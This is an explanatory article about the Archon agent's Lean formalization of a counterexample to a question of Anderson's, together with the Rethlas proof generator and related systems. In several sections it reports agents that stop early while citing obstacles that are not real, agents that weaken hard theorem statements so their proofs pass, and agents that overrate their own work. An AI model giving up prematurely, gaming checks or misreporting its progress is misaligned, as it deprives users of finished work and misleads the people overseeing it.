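LeanSearch, a search engine the team had published earlier, looks for theorems and definitions that approximately match a query. The team improved its accuracy for Archon and updated it to the latest version of Mathlib. If the search engine is reliable, a search that finds nothing is also useful, because the agent can then start building the missing result. If the search engine misses a theorem, Archon may spend hours proving something that Mathlib already has.

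Another tool connects the agents to Lean's language server, the program that sends error messages to a code editor. While a proof is incomplete, the server also shows which hypotheses are available and what remains to be proved, so an agent can try one step and use the result to choose the next. If the last line of the theorem `swap` above cited `Nat.add_comm b a` instead of `Nat.add_comm a b`, Lean would report that the cited theorem proves `b + a = a + b`, while the goal is `a + b = b + a`. The agent could then exchange the two arguments.

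Archon also has web search and a memory that preserves design decisions, failed approaches and useful techniques when a session restarts or the harness compresses a long context. Ju and colleagues found that the model needed explicit guidance on when to use its tools. The skills supply this guidance and build on an existing package of instructions for writing Lean with AI.

It is unclear how much of this a different model could use. The README strongly recommends Opus 4.6 and describes Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model as workable but less capable. It warns that weaker models may struggle with the complex instructions, and that Archon could then make them perform worse.

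Archon turns off Claude Code's permission prompts so that it can run unattended. The model can then run any command, change any file it has access to and use the network. frenzymath reports no harm from Opus 4.6 in its experiments, but still recommends running Archon in a container or under an account with few privileges.

### The finished project

The 19,448 lines of Lean fill 42 files. The main parts of the project are:

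```text
Anderson/
  Basic.lean           definitions of the properties
  QuasiCompleteRing/   criteria from Anderson and Farley
  CompleteDomain/      the ring T and the ideal Q
  Jensen/              the construction of A
  Main.lean            the bad quotient and the theorem
```

The `Jensen` directory contains the roughly 15,000 lines devoted to Jensen's corollary. It constructs $A$ from a growing sequence of *N-subrings*, which are well-behaved subrings of $T$. One file defines N-subrings, and the `Construction` subdirectory contains the transfinite recursion that produces the sequence. `Adjoin` adds new elements to a subring while preserving the required properties, and `CloseUp` deals with finitely generated ideals. `TransfiniteUnion.lean` shows that taking the union of all earlier stages preserves these properties. `KrullDomain` proves that certain intersections of subrings are UFDs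 and, despite its name, does not use the theory of Krull domains. `Application.lean` applies the general construction to $T$.

Ju and colleagues include a table that matches each step of the informal proof to a declaration in the code. A short claim often becomes several declarations. Rethlas's proof requires $T$ to be a complete local ring, and the code proves separately that $T$ is local (`T_isLocalRing`), Noetherian (`T_isNoetherianRing`) and complete (`T_isAdicComplete`). The claim that $T$ is Cohen–Macaulay of dimension two becomes one theorem about its dimension and another that its depth is at least two. The depth theorem is in the `Jensen` directory because the depth bound is a hypothesis of Jensen's corollary.

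Conversely, a single declaration can represent a lot of work. The rest of the project uses Jensen's corollary through one theorem, `jensen_special_case`, without referring to the code behind it.

The end of the argument keeps roughly the shape that Rethlas gave it:

| Informal claim | Lean declaration in `Main.lean` |
|---|---|
| $A$ is weakly quasi-complete | `a_isWeaklyQuasiComplete` |
| $Q \cap A$ has height one | `contraction_height_one` |
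| $Q \cap A = aA$ for a prime element $a$ | `ufd_height_one_principal` |
| $A/aA$ has dimension one | `quotient_prime_dim_one` |
| The completion of $A/aA$ is not a domain | `quotient_not_analytically_irreducible` |
| Some quotient of $A$ is bad | `exists_prime_bad_quotient` |
| A weakly quasi-complete ring need not be quasi-complete | `main_theorem` |

Each row is short enough for a mathematician to compare with the informal proof. If `contraction_height_one` had failed to compile, the failure would have identified which sentence of the proof the agents needed to reconsider.

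Archon also formalized Chevalley's theorem on complete rings, which Rethlas mentioned only as background and the main theorem does not need. The counterexample's proof is therefore somewhat shorter than the project's line count suggests.

### Overthinking

Ju and colleagues describe a recurring fault in how Archon handled difficult obligations, which they call "overthinking." When the informal source had a gap or Mathlib lacked the necessary theory, Archon sometimes postponed the obligation or searched for loosely related material before trying to prove anything. Archon eventually completed every obligation in the team's projects, so the fault only delayed the work, but the team is mildly concerned that such delays could add up to a serious bottleneck in much more complex projects.

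Throughput improved noticeably when the team told the agent to persist on a specific obligation, though Ju and colleagues give no figures. Version 0.1.0 of Archon also offers the option of having a separate agent program, such as OpenClaw, supervise Claude Code in place of the fixed loop. The supervisor watches for what the README calls "surrender patterns", such as the remark "Mathlib lacks infrastructure", and sends the Lean Agent back to work with better hints or a different strategy. frenzymath reports that this arrangement gave stronger results than the fixed loop.

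Other developers have written similar instructions. *AutoformBench (2026)*, a benchmark for formalizing advanced mathematics, tells agents that building missing Mathlib theory is part of the task. An agent that reports failure before it has used 10% of its budget receives a message that it has not worked hard enough and that missing lemmas are "expected, not a reason to stop". The benchmark dates from November 2026, more than half a year after the Anderson project, so developers were still planning for agents to give up too early.

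Persistence helps only if the approach can succeed. Archon's first approach to the transfinite construction could not, and the agents had to replace it in a large refactoring. Departing from the published proof is sometimes better, and Archon found an easier route to one of the key lemmas that way. Ju and colleagues conclude that the most effective intervention is case-by-case advice from an expert who can judge which route suits the available library. Instructing the agents to keep trying takes much less effort, but it does not help them choose a route.

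### Later versions

The team released version 0.2.0 after the Anderson formalization was complete. It appears to be the latest release, and higher version numbers online belong to an unrelated project also called Archon.

The new version lets a mathematician protect theorem signatures by listing them in `archon-protected.yaml`. Agents may not rename the listed theorems or change their statements. This guards against agents weakening a hard theorem to make it easier to prove. A person still has to check definitions such as `IsQuasiComplete`.

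Version 0.2.0 also includes critics, which are off by default. Each starts with a fresh context and examines one aspect of the project. For example, one questions the overall strategy, another looks at progress, and a third compares the Lean code with the informal plan. According to frenzymath, the critics address common failures from early experiments. They extend the reasoning behind the Plan Agent, since a critic that has not seen the failed attempts is less likely to repeat the assumptions behind them.

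Another option runs models from Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek in parallel on separate copies of the same files. When one model finishes a file cleanly, the others get ten more minutes. A merging agent then chooses the best proof of each declaration from the complete copies. However, the same README says that nobody has tested models other than Opus and Sonnet, so it offers no evidence that the extra models help.

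To make mistakes easier to undo, Archon also now saves the project after every phase and lets users start a new branch from any earlier state. A dedicated agent handles refactoring. The Plan Agent maintains a *blueprint*, an informal account of the proof that it writes before the corresponding Lean files. An automatic check looks for places where the blueprint and the Lean files no longer match.

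*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design, motivated by the same kinds of failure. It reports that agents in long runs lose track of the whole argument, overrate their own work and cannot recover once they have drifted from the intended theorem. Its system has four agents. One drafts a blueprint, another checks that the Lean statements match the intended theorems, a third proves individual lemmas and the last repairs faults that affect several lemmas. No agent approves its own work, and every change must pass an automatic check before it enters the project.

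LeanMarathon formalized all seven target theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems, proving 258 lemmas and theorems in the process. A commercial system that Zhang and colleagues describe as a single agent failed on both papers after tens of hours. They did not test Archon, so the result does not show whether LeanMarathon's design is better than Archon's. The tasks also differed, because Zhang and colleagues concentrate on cases where Mathlib already covers the necessary background, while much of Archon's work on Anderson's question went into building theory that Mathlib lacked.

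## How Rethlas and Archon passed information

Ju and colleagues describe their informal system, Rethlas, and their formal system, Archon, working largely in sequence on Anderson's question, although they write that the two "operate in tandem". Rethlas revised its proof until its internal verifier accepted it, and Archon then received the proof as a file and formalized it. Archon also had a tool for requesting mathematical help from other models, including Rethlas, but Ju and colleagues recount no case in which it sent a problem back to Rethlas.

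### Rethlas's generator and verifier

Rethlas consists of two agents, which both ran GPT-5.4 inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The generation agent writes a proof and the verification agent checks it for mistakes. If the verification agent finds any, the generation agent receives the objections and revises the proof.

The generation agent works from written instructions for common research steps, such as working out toy examples, looking for counterexamples to a doubtful claim and dividing a problem into subgoals. It chooses which instructions to use and in what order. If it tries every plan directly and none works, it starts several subagents in parallel. Each subagent develops one plan but also receives a description of the difficulties that came up in the others. If all the subagents fail, the generation agent looks for a common cause before drawing up new plans.

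The verification agent reads the whole proof. It examines skipped steps and considers whether an unused hypothesis indicates a missing argument. For each citation, it checks that the theorem exists, that it applies, and that its terms mean the same thing in the proof and the source. Many algebraists, for example, use "local ring" only for Noetherian rings, while Mathlib's definition does not require this.

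The lecture notes *Natural-Language Proof Systems* describe how the two agents communicate in the released code, which may differ from the version that answered Anderson's question. The generation agent calls the verification agent only when it has a complete proof. It sends the statement and the proof, without the failed plans that came before. The reply lists critical errors, gaps and suggested repairs, and accepts the proof only if there are no errors and no gaps. A very strict reader of Rethlas's final proof could have returned something like this:

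```json
{
  "verification_report": {
    "critical_errors": [],
    "gaps": ["The map from T to power series in u and v
              is not shown to be injective."]
  },
  "verdict": "wrong",
  "repair_hints": "Show that x^2 - yz generates the kernel."
}
```

Rethlas's verification agent accepted the proof despite this omission. Ju and colleagues consider such omitted details negligible to a human mathematician but necessary in Lean.

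The verification agent can also miss a more serious fault. Ju and colleagues gave Rethlas a problem about algebraic groups (groups defined by polynomial equations). The proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book that Rethlas could not access, so Rethlas cited a theorem from a survey article instead. That theorem, as stated, does not include the assertion the proof needs. The verification agent accepted the proof anyway, although it is supposed to check citations. The result is correct, and human experts supplied the right reference.

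Revising a proof until reviewers accept it can also produce an argument whose errors they no longer notice, a weakness that Lean's kernel does not have. *Natural-Language Proof Systems* lists this weakness among the known limitations of AI Co-Mathematician, another multi-agent research system.

### The handover file

Rethlas's Markdown file is plain text with simple marks for headings. Each lemma has a label, a statement and a proof, and so does the final theorem. Shortened, the lemma that uses Jensen's corollary looks like this:

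```text
# lemma lem:jensen_special_case

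## statement
There exists a 2-dimensional local UFD A ...

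## proof
...
Complete cited statement:
Corollary 2.4 of Jensen, ...
(paper_id: ..., theorem_id: Corollary 2.4, ...)
"Let (T,M) be a complete local ring ..."

We apply this with the ring T from
Lemma \ref{lem:complete_domain_choice} ...
```

The file quotes each cited theorem in full, with its number and an identifier for the paper. The hypotheses of Jensen's corollary appear directly above Rethlas's reasons why $T$ satisfies them, so a reader can check how Rethlas applied the corollary without opening Jensen's paper.

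The file doesn't contain everything needed to prove the corollary. It names Anderson, Farley, Jensen and Chevalley, but not Heitmann or Loepp, whose papers Jensen relies on. Ju and colleagues report no human help beyond downloading PDFs, so Archon presumably identified the two missing papers by following Jensen's references.

Ju and colleagues do not say outright that Archon received exactly this file, but the names in the code make it very likely:

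| Label in Rethlas's file | Name in Archon's project |
|---|---|
| `lem:complete_domain_choice` | the directory `CompleteDomain` |
| `lem:jensen_special_case` | `jensen_special_case` |
| `lem:a_is_weak_and_has_bad_quotient` | `a_isWeaklyQuasiComplete` and `exists_prime_bad_quotient` |
| `thm:main` | `main_theorem` |

While it works, Rethlas keeps a memory of examples, counterexamples and plans. In the released code, this memory also has separate sections for failed approaches and for the verification agent's reports. The final file includes none of this, so a reader cannot tell from it that Plans A and C failed. The omission did little harm here, because Archon never needed to replace Rethlas's overall argument. If it had needed to, it might have spent time on plans that Rethlas had already abandoned.

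Archon does not need Rethlas as its source. For the two FirstProof problems, it worked from informal proofs that OpenAI had published.

### Ask Informal Agent

When the Lean Agent needs mathematics that goes beyond the informal proof it received, it can use a tool called Ask Informal Agent, which sends a question to another model and returns an answer in ordinary language. The answer may be a proof of a smaller claim or a different strategy for a larger one.

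The tool usually makes a short call to one of Google's Gemini models. For a harder problem, it can start Rethlas, which takes longer but can search the literature and verify its own answer. Archon stores the reply as a candidate route, separately from the published references. A wrong answer can waste time, but the Lean Agent still has to prove everything in Lean.

Ju and colleagues write that during the Anderson run Archon repaired the gaps "without human input or additional informal context", and that it proved the missing injectivity without consulting any external reference. Rethlas therefore probably did not help with those repairs.

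It is less clear whether Gemini helped elsewhere. Ju and colleagues write that Archon "independently identified" Kaplansky's criterion, which let it avoid the theory of Krull domains. None of the reference papers contains the criterion. But Ask Informal Agent is part of Archon, so this wording doesn't rule out that Gemini suggested it. Claude may equally well have known the criterion already, since it is a standard result.

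The public version of Archon has a simpler tool that asks an outside model for a proof sketch in a single call. According to frenzymath, the internal version is more complex and not yet ready for release, but the single call causes no "obvious performance drop" in practice. frenzymath suggests that this is because Claude Code checks and refines the sketches itself. The README recommends giving Archon access to an outside model but does not require it.

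frenzymath gives no measurements, so this is only an impression. It is plausible, though, because most questions already went to Gemini as short calls. The simplification would mainly affect the few hard questions for which Archon might have called Rethlas, and a difference there would be easy to miss in everyday use.

### Revising the plan after a failed proof

*Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues) describes a system that routinely changes its plan when a formal proof fails. The plan, called a blueprint, is a graph of definitions and lemmas, stated in Lean, that lead to the target theorem. Provers work on the lemmas in parallel, and each has access only to its own lemma and the earlier results that the blueprint allows it to use.

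Every lemma ends up solved, unsolved or "formally negated", meaning Lean has checked a proof that the lemma is false. If any lemma remains unproved, the system uses the provers' diagnoses to rewrite the blueprint. It can split a hard lemma into easier ones, let a lemma use additional results, or fix or remove a false lemma. Lemmas that already have proofs keep their exact statements, so the work on them is not lost.

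Goedel-Architect revises its formal plan, which differs from sending a failed lemma back to Rethlas. A proof in ordinary language is only an optional guide to the first version of that plan.

Chung and colleagues tested the system with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model. The system solved 597 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems in Lean, with up to four attempts per problem. The run cost $985.67, or about $1.65 per solved problem. On MiniF2F, an easier set of competition problems, the system solved 99.2% on the first attempt.

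A comparison on 200 PutnamBench problems gives a better idea of what the blueprint adds. All four methods used the same model:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Sampling complete proofs | under 7% |
| One agent with the Lean compiler and library search | about 55% |
| Blueprint with revisions | about 80% |
| Blueprint with revisions, started from an informal proof sketch | 92.5% |

The rise from 55% to 80% combines the effects of dividing the problem into lemmas and revising that division, so it does not show how much the revisions contribute. The informal sketch adds another 12.5 points, even though its information travels in only one direction, as it did from Rethlas to Archon. These percentages come from competition problems, which have much shorter proofs and rarely require new library theory, so they do not predict how either design would perform on a project like Anderson's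 question.

Letting a model rewrite its plan also risks weakening the target theorem. *BlueprintRepair* (2026) limits the model to ten kinds of local edit, each naming the lemma it changes, and does not let it edit the target theorem. Lean checks every edit the system applies. On a benchmark of deliberately constructed failures, this approach cost less and reached a working proof faster than unrestricted rewriting.

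### When the informal proof has to change

Most obstacles in a formalization do not require a new informal proof. Rethlas left out the proof of injectivity and left a small gap in its argument that $Q$ needs two generators, but both claims were true and Archon could prove them. Missing library theory often takes much more work to fill in, but it does not make the informal proof wrong.

Archon could not have repaired a false lemma by writing more Lean code. Suppose Rethlas had chosen $T = \mathbb{C}[\![x,y]\!]$, the ring of power series in two variables. Jensen's corollary would still have produced a weakly quasi-complete ring $A$ with completion $T$. But this $T$ is a UFD, so all its height-one primes are principal, and the ideal $Q$ that the rest of the proof needs would not exist. Archon would have needed a different ring or a different argument, and finding one is the kind of work that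 Rethlas does.

Ju and colleagues give a real example of a proof that cannot be repaired even though the theorem is true. In the algebraic group problem, the task was to decide whether two one-parameter subgroups that become conjugate over a larger field are already conjugate over the original one. Rethlas used the groups' root systems to prove that they are. GPT-5.5 Pro reached the same conclusion by reducing the problem to perfect fields, for which Ju and colleagues had told it to assume the result. But the reduction depends on a claim that two cohomology sets match, which is false in general. A formalizer given this proof could not complete it by adding detail and would need a new strategy.

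It can be hard to tell that a lemma is false, because Lean's error messages concern the failed proof attempt, and a true lemma that is hard to prove can produce the same messages. A proof of the lemma's negation settles the question, which is why Goedel-Architect's third label is useful. Without such a proof, the instructions to persist that helped Archon with difficult obligations could also keep an agent working on an impossible one for days.

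Calling Rethlas again would have taken little time by comparison. Rethlas had found the whole proof in about a hundredth of the time the formalization took, so even several unnecessary calls would have added only a few percent to the total. Much of the Lean code could also be reused if the informal proof changed. If Archon had to replace $T$, for instance, it could probably keep most of the `Jensen` directory, because a separate file applies the general construction to $T$. Files that relied on special properties of the old ring would stop compiling, which would show the agents where to make changes.

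All the lemmas in Rethlas's file were true, so the Anderson run did not test whether Archon would detect a false lemma and request a new proof. Archon's most serious failure came from its own first plan for the transfinite construction, so Rethlas had nothing to correct.

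## Filling gaps in the proof and in Mathlib

Rethlas's proof was correct but far from complete by Lean's standards. It omitted some steps and justified others by citing published theorems that Mathlib did not contain. One of the published proofs behind Jensen's corollary also relied on the theory of Krull domains, which Mathlib lacked. To deal with these gaps, Archon looked up results in Mathlib, built arguments itself and found routes that avoided the missing material.

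### Steps that Rethlas left out

Ju and colleagues describe two omissions, both about the ring $T = \mathbb{C}[\![x,y,z]\!]/(x^2-yz)$. To prove that $T$ is a domain, Rethlas substituted $uv$ for $x$, $u^2$ for $y$ and $v^2$ for $z$. This substitution turns every power series in $x$, $y$ and $z$ into a power series in $u$ and $v$, and every multiple of $x^2-yz$ into zero. The proof also needs the converse, that only multiples of $x^2-yz$ become zero. Otherwise some nonzero elements of $T$ would become zero, and $T$ might not be a domain even though $\mathbb{C}[\![u,v]\!]$ is one.

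Archon proved the converse coefficient by coefficient. Given a series $f$ that becomes zero, it constructed the series $q$ with $f = (x^2-yz)\,q$ and checked the equation term by term. Ju and colleagues do not print the formula, but it is easy to find one. Write $a_{ijk}$ for the coefficient of $x^iy^jz^k$ in $f$. The substitution turns this monomial into $u^{i+2j}v^{i+2k}$, so two monomials become equal exactly when one can get from one to the other by exchanging $x^2$ for $yz$ or the reverse. For instance, $x^4$, $x^2yz$ and $y^2z^2$ all become $u^4v^4$. Each such family is finite, and $f$ becomes zero exactly when the coefficients in every family add up to zero. If $a+b+c=0$, then

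$$ax^4 + bx^2yz + cy^2z^2 = (x^2-yz)\big(ax^2 + (a+b)yz\big).$$

In general, the coefficient of $x^iy^jz^k$ in $q$ is

$$q_{ijk} = a_{i+2,\,j,\,k} + a_{i+4,\,j-1,\,k-1} + a_{i+6,\,j-2,\,k-2} + \cdots,$$

where the sum stops before an exponent of $y$ or $z$ becomes negative. The coefficient of $x^iy^jz^k$ in $(x^2-yz)\,q$ is $q_{i-2,\,j,\,k} - q_{i,\,j-1,\,k-1}$, with $q$ counted as zero wherever an index is negative. When $i \geq 2$, all terms of the two sums cancel except $a_{ijk}$. When $i$ is 0 or 1, only the second sum remains, and it contains every coefficient of the family except $a_{ijk}$. Since the family adds up to zero, the result is again $a_{ijk}$. All the sums are finite, so the proof raises no questions of convergence.

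On paper, a mathematician would probably replace every $x^2$ by $yz$, which puts each element of $T$ in the form $g(y,z) + x\,h(y,z)$. Substituting $x = uv$, $y = u^2$ and $z = v^2$ then gives $g(u^2,v^2) + uv\,h(u^2,v^2)$. The first term has only even exponents and the second only odd ones, so they cannot cancel, and the sum is zero only if $g$ and $h$ are both zero. In Lean, one would also have to justify making infinitely many replacements in a power series, which the explicit formula for $q$ does.

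The other omission concerns the size of $T$. Jensen's corollary requires $T$ to have as many elements as $T/M = \mathbb{C}$, which has $\mathfrak{c} = 2^{\aleph_0}$ elements, where $\aleph_0$ is the number of natural numbers. A power series in three variables has one complex coefficient for each of $\aleph_0$ monomials, so there are $\mathfrak{c}^{\aleph_0}$ such series. This number is again $\mathfrak{c}$. One can encode each complex number as an infinite sequence of binary digits, and therefore a power series as an infinite list of such sequences. Since all pairs of natural numbers fit into a single list, one can merge these sequences into one, which encodes a single complex number.

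Since $T$ is a quotient of this power series ring and contains $\mathbb{C}$, it also has $\mathfrak{c}$ elements. Archon found the equation $\mathfrak{c}^{\aleph_0} = \mathfrak{c}$ in Mathlib and applied it.

The equation $\kappa^{\aleph_0} = \kappa$ fails for some infinite cardinals $\kappa$. It fails for $\aleph_0$ because there are uncountably many power series with rational coefficients but only countably many rational numbers. It can also fail for uncountable cardinals. Let $\aleph_\omega$ be the smallest cardinal larger than all of $\aleph_0, \aleph_1, \aleph_2, \ldots$, and take any list of $\aleph_\omega$ infinite sequences with entries from a set of $\aleph_\omega$ elements. Construct a new sequence by choosing its $n$-th entry to differ from the $n$-th entries of the first $\aleph_n$ sequences, which is possible because there are at most $\aleph_n$ entries to avoid. The new sequence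 differs from every sequence on the list, so $\aleph_\omega^{\aleph_0}$ is larger than $\aleph_\omega$. Therefore a field with $\aleph_\omega$ elements has fewer elements than its power series ring.

Jiang and colleagues justify the size of $T$ by claiming that over any uncountable field there are only as many power series in finitely many variables as there are field elements. This is false for some uncountable fields but true for $\mathbb{C}$, so the counterexample still stands. Rethlas's own file states the claim only for $\mathbb{C}$. Nobody could have proved the general claim in Lean. Human experts verified the proofs that Jiang and colleagues collect, but a reader who knows that the conclusion is right can easily miss a false reason for it.

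### Theorems that Rethlas cited

Archon could have declared the cited theorems as axioms. For Farley's criterion, the declaration might have looked like this, with `PrimesMeet R` standing for the condition that every nonzero prime ideal of the completion meets $R$ in more than zero:

```lean
axiom farley_criterion
    (R : Type) [CommRing R] [IsDomain R]
    [IsLocalRing R] [IsNoetherianRing R] :
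    IsWeaklyQuasiComplete R ↔ PrimesMeet R
```

The project would have compiled, but its main theorem would have depended on Farley's proof being correct and on Archon having copied the statement accurately. Archon instead proved the cited results in Lean:

| Published result | Lean declaration |
|---|---|
| Anderson: a ring is quasi-complete exactly when all its proper quotients are weakly quasi-complete | `isQuasiComplete_iff_quotients_wqc` |
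| Anderson: a one-dimensional local domain is weakly quasi-complete exactly when it is analytically irreducible | `dim1_wqc_iff_analyticallyIrreducible` |
| Farley: a local domain is weakly quasi-complete exactly when every nonzero prime of its completion meets it in more than zero | `isWeaklyQuasiComplete_iff_primes_meet` |
| Chevalley: a complete local ring is quasi-complete | `anderson_complete_isQuasiComplete` |

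The name of the last declaration reflects its source, since Archon followed Anderson's later proof of a more general theorem rather than Chevalley's original 1943 argument.

The counterexample does not directly need Chevalley's theorem, but Archon could not have avoided it altogether, because Farley's criterion implies a special case of it. A complete domain $R$ is its own completion, so every nonzero prime ideal $P$ of the completion satisfies $P \cap R = P \neq 0$. By the criterion, $R$ is weakly quasi-complete, which is Chevalley's theorem for chains of ideals in $R$ with intersection zero. Any proof of the criterion therefore also proves this case, so removing the separate file on Chevalley's theorem might not shorten the project much.

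Proving the cited results in Lean also makes errors in the citations harmless. Ju and colleagues refer to Anderson's quotient criterion as Theorem 1.3 in one appendix and as item 3 of Theorem 5 in another. A reader can find the proof in the Lean code without working out which reference is right.

Jensen's corollary was by far the largest of the cited results. The transfinite recursion builds $A$ from a sequence of subrings of $T$, and one of its lemmas depended on the theory of Krull domains.

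### The ring in Heitmann's Lemma 4

The lemma is Lemma 4 of Heitmann's 1993 paper. Let $R$ be one of the subrings in the sequence. It is a local UFD inside $T$. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be elements of $R$ with no common prime factor, and suppose that an element $c$ of $R$ can be written as

$$c = x_1y_1 + x_2y_2,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie in $T$ but are transcendental over $R$, meaning that neither satisfies a nonzero polynomial equation with coefficients in $R$. The recursion needs a larger UFD in which $c$ is a combination of $y_1$ and $y_2$. Heitmann's construction starts from

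$$A_1 = R[x_1, 1/y_2], \qquad A_2 = R[x_2, 1/y_1], \qquad \widetilde{R} = A_1 \cap A_2.$$

The elements of $A_1$ are polynomials in $x_1$ with coefficients in $R$, divided by powers of $y_2$, and $A_2$ is the same with the indices exchanged. The element $x_1$ lies in $A_1$ by definition, and it lies in $A_2$ because $x_1 = (c - x_2y_2)/y_1$. By symmetry $x_2$ also lies in both rings, so $\widetilde{R}$ contains both coefficients in $c = x_1y_1 + x_2y_2$. Inverting the elements of $\widetilde{R}$ that lie in $T$ but outside the maximal ideal of $T$ gives the local ring $S$. The lemma is that $S$ is a UFD.

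This needs a proof because an intersection of two UFDs is not always a UFD. For example, the numbers $a+b\sqrt{-5}$ with integers $a$ and $b$ do not form a UFD, since 6 has two different factorizations. Allowing powers of 2 as denominators gives a UFD, and instead allowing all of these numbers with $a-b$ odd as denominators gives a different UFD. The intersection of these two UFDs is the original ring.

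### The published route through Krull domains

A *discrete valuation* on a field assigns an integer to every nonzero element. For example, one valuation on the rational numbers assigns to each nonzero number the exponent of 2 in its prime factorization, so 12 has value 2 and 3/4 has value −2. The value of a product is the sum of the values, and the value of a sum is at least the smaller of the two values.

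A *Krull domain* is a domain determined by a family of discrete valuations on its fraction field. A nonzero fraction belongs to the domain exactly when none of its values is negative, and each nonzero fraction has a nonzero value for only finitely many of the valuations. The integers are an example, with one valuation for each prime number, and every UFD is a Krull domain for the same reason. The converse fails, since the numbers $a+b\sqrt{-5}$ with $a$ and $b$ integers form a Krull domain that is not a UFD.

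Heitmann's proof shows that the intersection is a Krull domain and then uses the classification of its height-one prime ideals. Ju and colleagues print a version of this route that a person wrote for a later experiment on human help:

1. $A_1$ and $A_2$ are UFDs, because polynomial rings over a UFD are UFDs and adding inverses preserves unique factorization. Hence both are Krull domains.
2. $A_1$ and $A_2$ have the same fraction field, since $x_2 = (c-x_1y_1)/y_2$. Their intersection $\widetilde{R}$ is therefore a Krull domain, described by the valuations of both rings together.
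3. A prime factor $p$ of $y_1$ in $R$ remains prime in $A_1$ but becomes a unit in $A_2$. It therefore has value 1 for exactly one valuation and value 0 for all the others, so it is prime in $\widetilde{R}$. The same holds for prime factors of $y_2$.
4. Adding an inverse of $y_1y_2$ turns $\widetilde{R}$ into $R[x_1, 1/(y_1y_2)]$, which is a UFD.
5. By a variant of a theorem of Nagata, a Krull domain is a UFD if it becomes one when one inverts a product of prime elements. So $\widetilde{R}$ is a UFD.
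6. Adding further inverses preserves unique factorization, so $S$ is a UFD.

This takes about a page on paper. In Lean it requires defining Krull domains, proving that intersections of them are Krull domains, and constructing a valuation for each prime element. Mathlib already defined discrete valuation rings, and its file *Adic valuations on Dedekind domains* constructs a valuation for each maximal ideal of a Dedekind domain, which is essentially a Krull domain of dimension one. But $\widetilde{R}$ contains polynomials over $R$ and generally has a higher dimension, so that file does not cover it.

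The written version also has gaps. Its suggested definition of a Krull domain is a domain that equals the intersection of all the valuation subrings of its fraction field that contain it. For each nonzero element of the field, a valuation subring contains the element or its inverse, but its valuation need not take integer values. The suggested condition therefore describes a much larger class, the integrally closed domains. For example, the ring of all algebraic integers satisfies it, but in that ring repeatedly taking square roots splits 2 into arbitrarily many nonunits, which is impossible in a Krull domain. Later steps in the document use the correct definition.

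Step 3 also has a small gap. The document argues that $p$ is prime because nothing with its values can be decomposed further, but this only shows that $p$ is irreducible, and irreducible elements are not always prime. In $\mathbb{Z}[\sqrt{-5}]$, for instance, 2 is irreducible and divides $(1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5}) = 6$ but neither factor. To repair the step, suppose that $p$ divides $ab$ in $\widetilde{R}$. The one valuation that is positive on $p$ must be positive on $a$ or $b$, say on $a$. Then $a/p$ has no negative values, so it belongs to $\widetilde{R}$ and $p$ divides $a$.

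### Archon's route through Kaplansky's criterion

Archon used a criterion that nLab credits to the algebraist Irving Kaplansky. By this criterion, a domain has unique factorization exactly when one can find a prime element in each of its nonzero prime ideals. In Lean, the direction that Archon needed could read:

```lean
theorem kaplansky
    (R : Type) [CommRing R] [IsDomain R]
    (h : ∀ P : Ideal R, P.IsPrime → P ≠ ⊥ →
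      ∃ p ∈ P, Prime p) :
    UniqueFactorizationMonoid R := by
  sorry
```

The symbol `⊥` is Mathlib's notation for the zero ideal.

*Formalizing Kaplansky's criterion* (Uthaiwat, 2023) describes the lemma that is the main step in proving the criterion: if $ab$ is a product of prime elements, then $a$ is a unit times a possibly empty product of prime elements. We call elements of this form *factorable*. Suppose that some nonzero $x$ is not factorable. By the lemma, no multiple of $x$ is factorable, so there is an ideal maximal among those that contain $x$ but no factorable element. A standard argument shows that this ideal is prime, so by hypothesis it contains a prime element. But prime elements are factorable, which is a contradiction. Every nonzero element is therefore factorable, and factorizations into primes are essentially unique.

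Ju and colleagues describe Archon's use of the criterion only in outline. It can be applied to $\widetilde{R}$ as follows, without any valuations.

Let $p$ be a prime factor of $y_1$ in $R$. It is still prime in $A_1$, because it does not divide $y_2$. Let $a$ be an element of $\widetilde{R}$. If $p$ divides $a$ in $A_1$, then $a/p$ lies in $A_1$. It also lies in $A_2$, which contains $1/p$, so it lies in $\widetilde{R}$. Thus $p$ divides $a$ in $\widetilde{R}$ exactly when it divides $a$ in $A_1$, so $p$ is prime in $\widetilde{R}$. The prime factors of $y_2$ are prime in $\widetilde{R}$ by the same argument with $A_2$.

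Let $P$ be a nonzero prime ideal of $\widetilde{R}$ and let $y = y_1y_2$. If $P$ contains $y$, it contains one of the prime factors of $y$, so $P$ satisfies the criterion.

If $P$ does not contain $y$, inverting $y$ gives the UFD $R[x_1, 1/y]$, in which $P$ generates a nonzero prime ideal. That ideal contains a prime element $q$. The prime factors of $y$ are units in the larger ring, so one can multiply or divide $q$ by them until $q$ lies in $\widetilde{R}$ and none of them divides it there. The divisions stop because a nonzero element of the UFD $A_1$ or $A_2$ is divisible by a given prime only finitely often. Since $P$ contains $y^n q$ for some $n$ but does not contain $y$, it contains $q$.

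It remains to show that $q$ is prime in $\widetilde{R}$. Suppose $q$ divides $ab$ there. In the larger ring $q$ divides $a$ or $b$, say $a$, so $y^na = qr$ for some $n$ and some $r$ in $\widetilde{R}$. Every prime factor of $y^n$ divides $qr$ but not $q$, so it divides $r$. Cancelling these factors one at a time gives $a = qr'$ with $r'$ in $\widetilde{R}$. Hence $q$ divides $a$, and $\widetilde{R}$ is a UFD by Kaplansky's criterion.

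Steps 1, 4 and 6 of the published route are still necessary. With the detour, Archon does not need to define Krull domains, prove the theorem about their intersections or develop the theory of *divisorial ideals*, which Ju and colleagues name as part of the infrastructure Heitmann's argument would have required. They call the resulting code more concise but do not estimate how many lines Archon saved.

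The intermediate rings in Heitmann's construction need not be Noetherian, so a more familiar test for unique factorization would not have been enough. That test, proved in the Stacks project, is that a Noetherian domain is a UFD exactly when every height-one prime ideal is principal. Kaplansky's criterion does not require the domain to be Noetherian.

### What Mathlib contained

Kaplansky's criterion had already been formalized in Lean. Mathlib's file *Unique factorization and ascending chain condition on ideals* contains a proof of the easier half, that every nonzero prime ideal of a UFD contains a prime element. Uthaiwat had formalized the full criterion in a separate repository by September 2023 and was preparing to submit it to Mathlib. In October 2024, Riccardo Brasca, who hosts the repository, confirmed that it contained a proof of both directions (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024). Ju and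 colleagues do not say whether Archon found the harder half in Mathlib or wrote its own proof.

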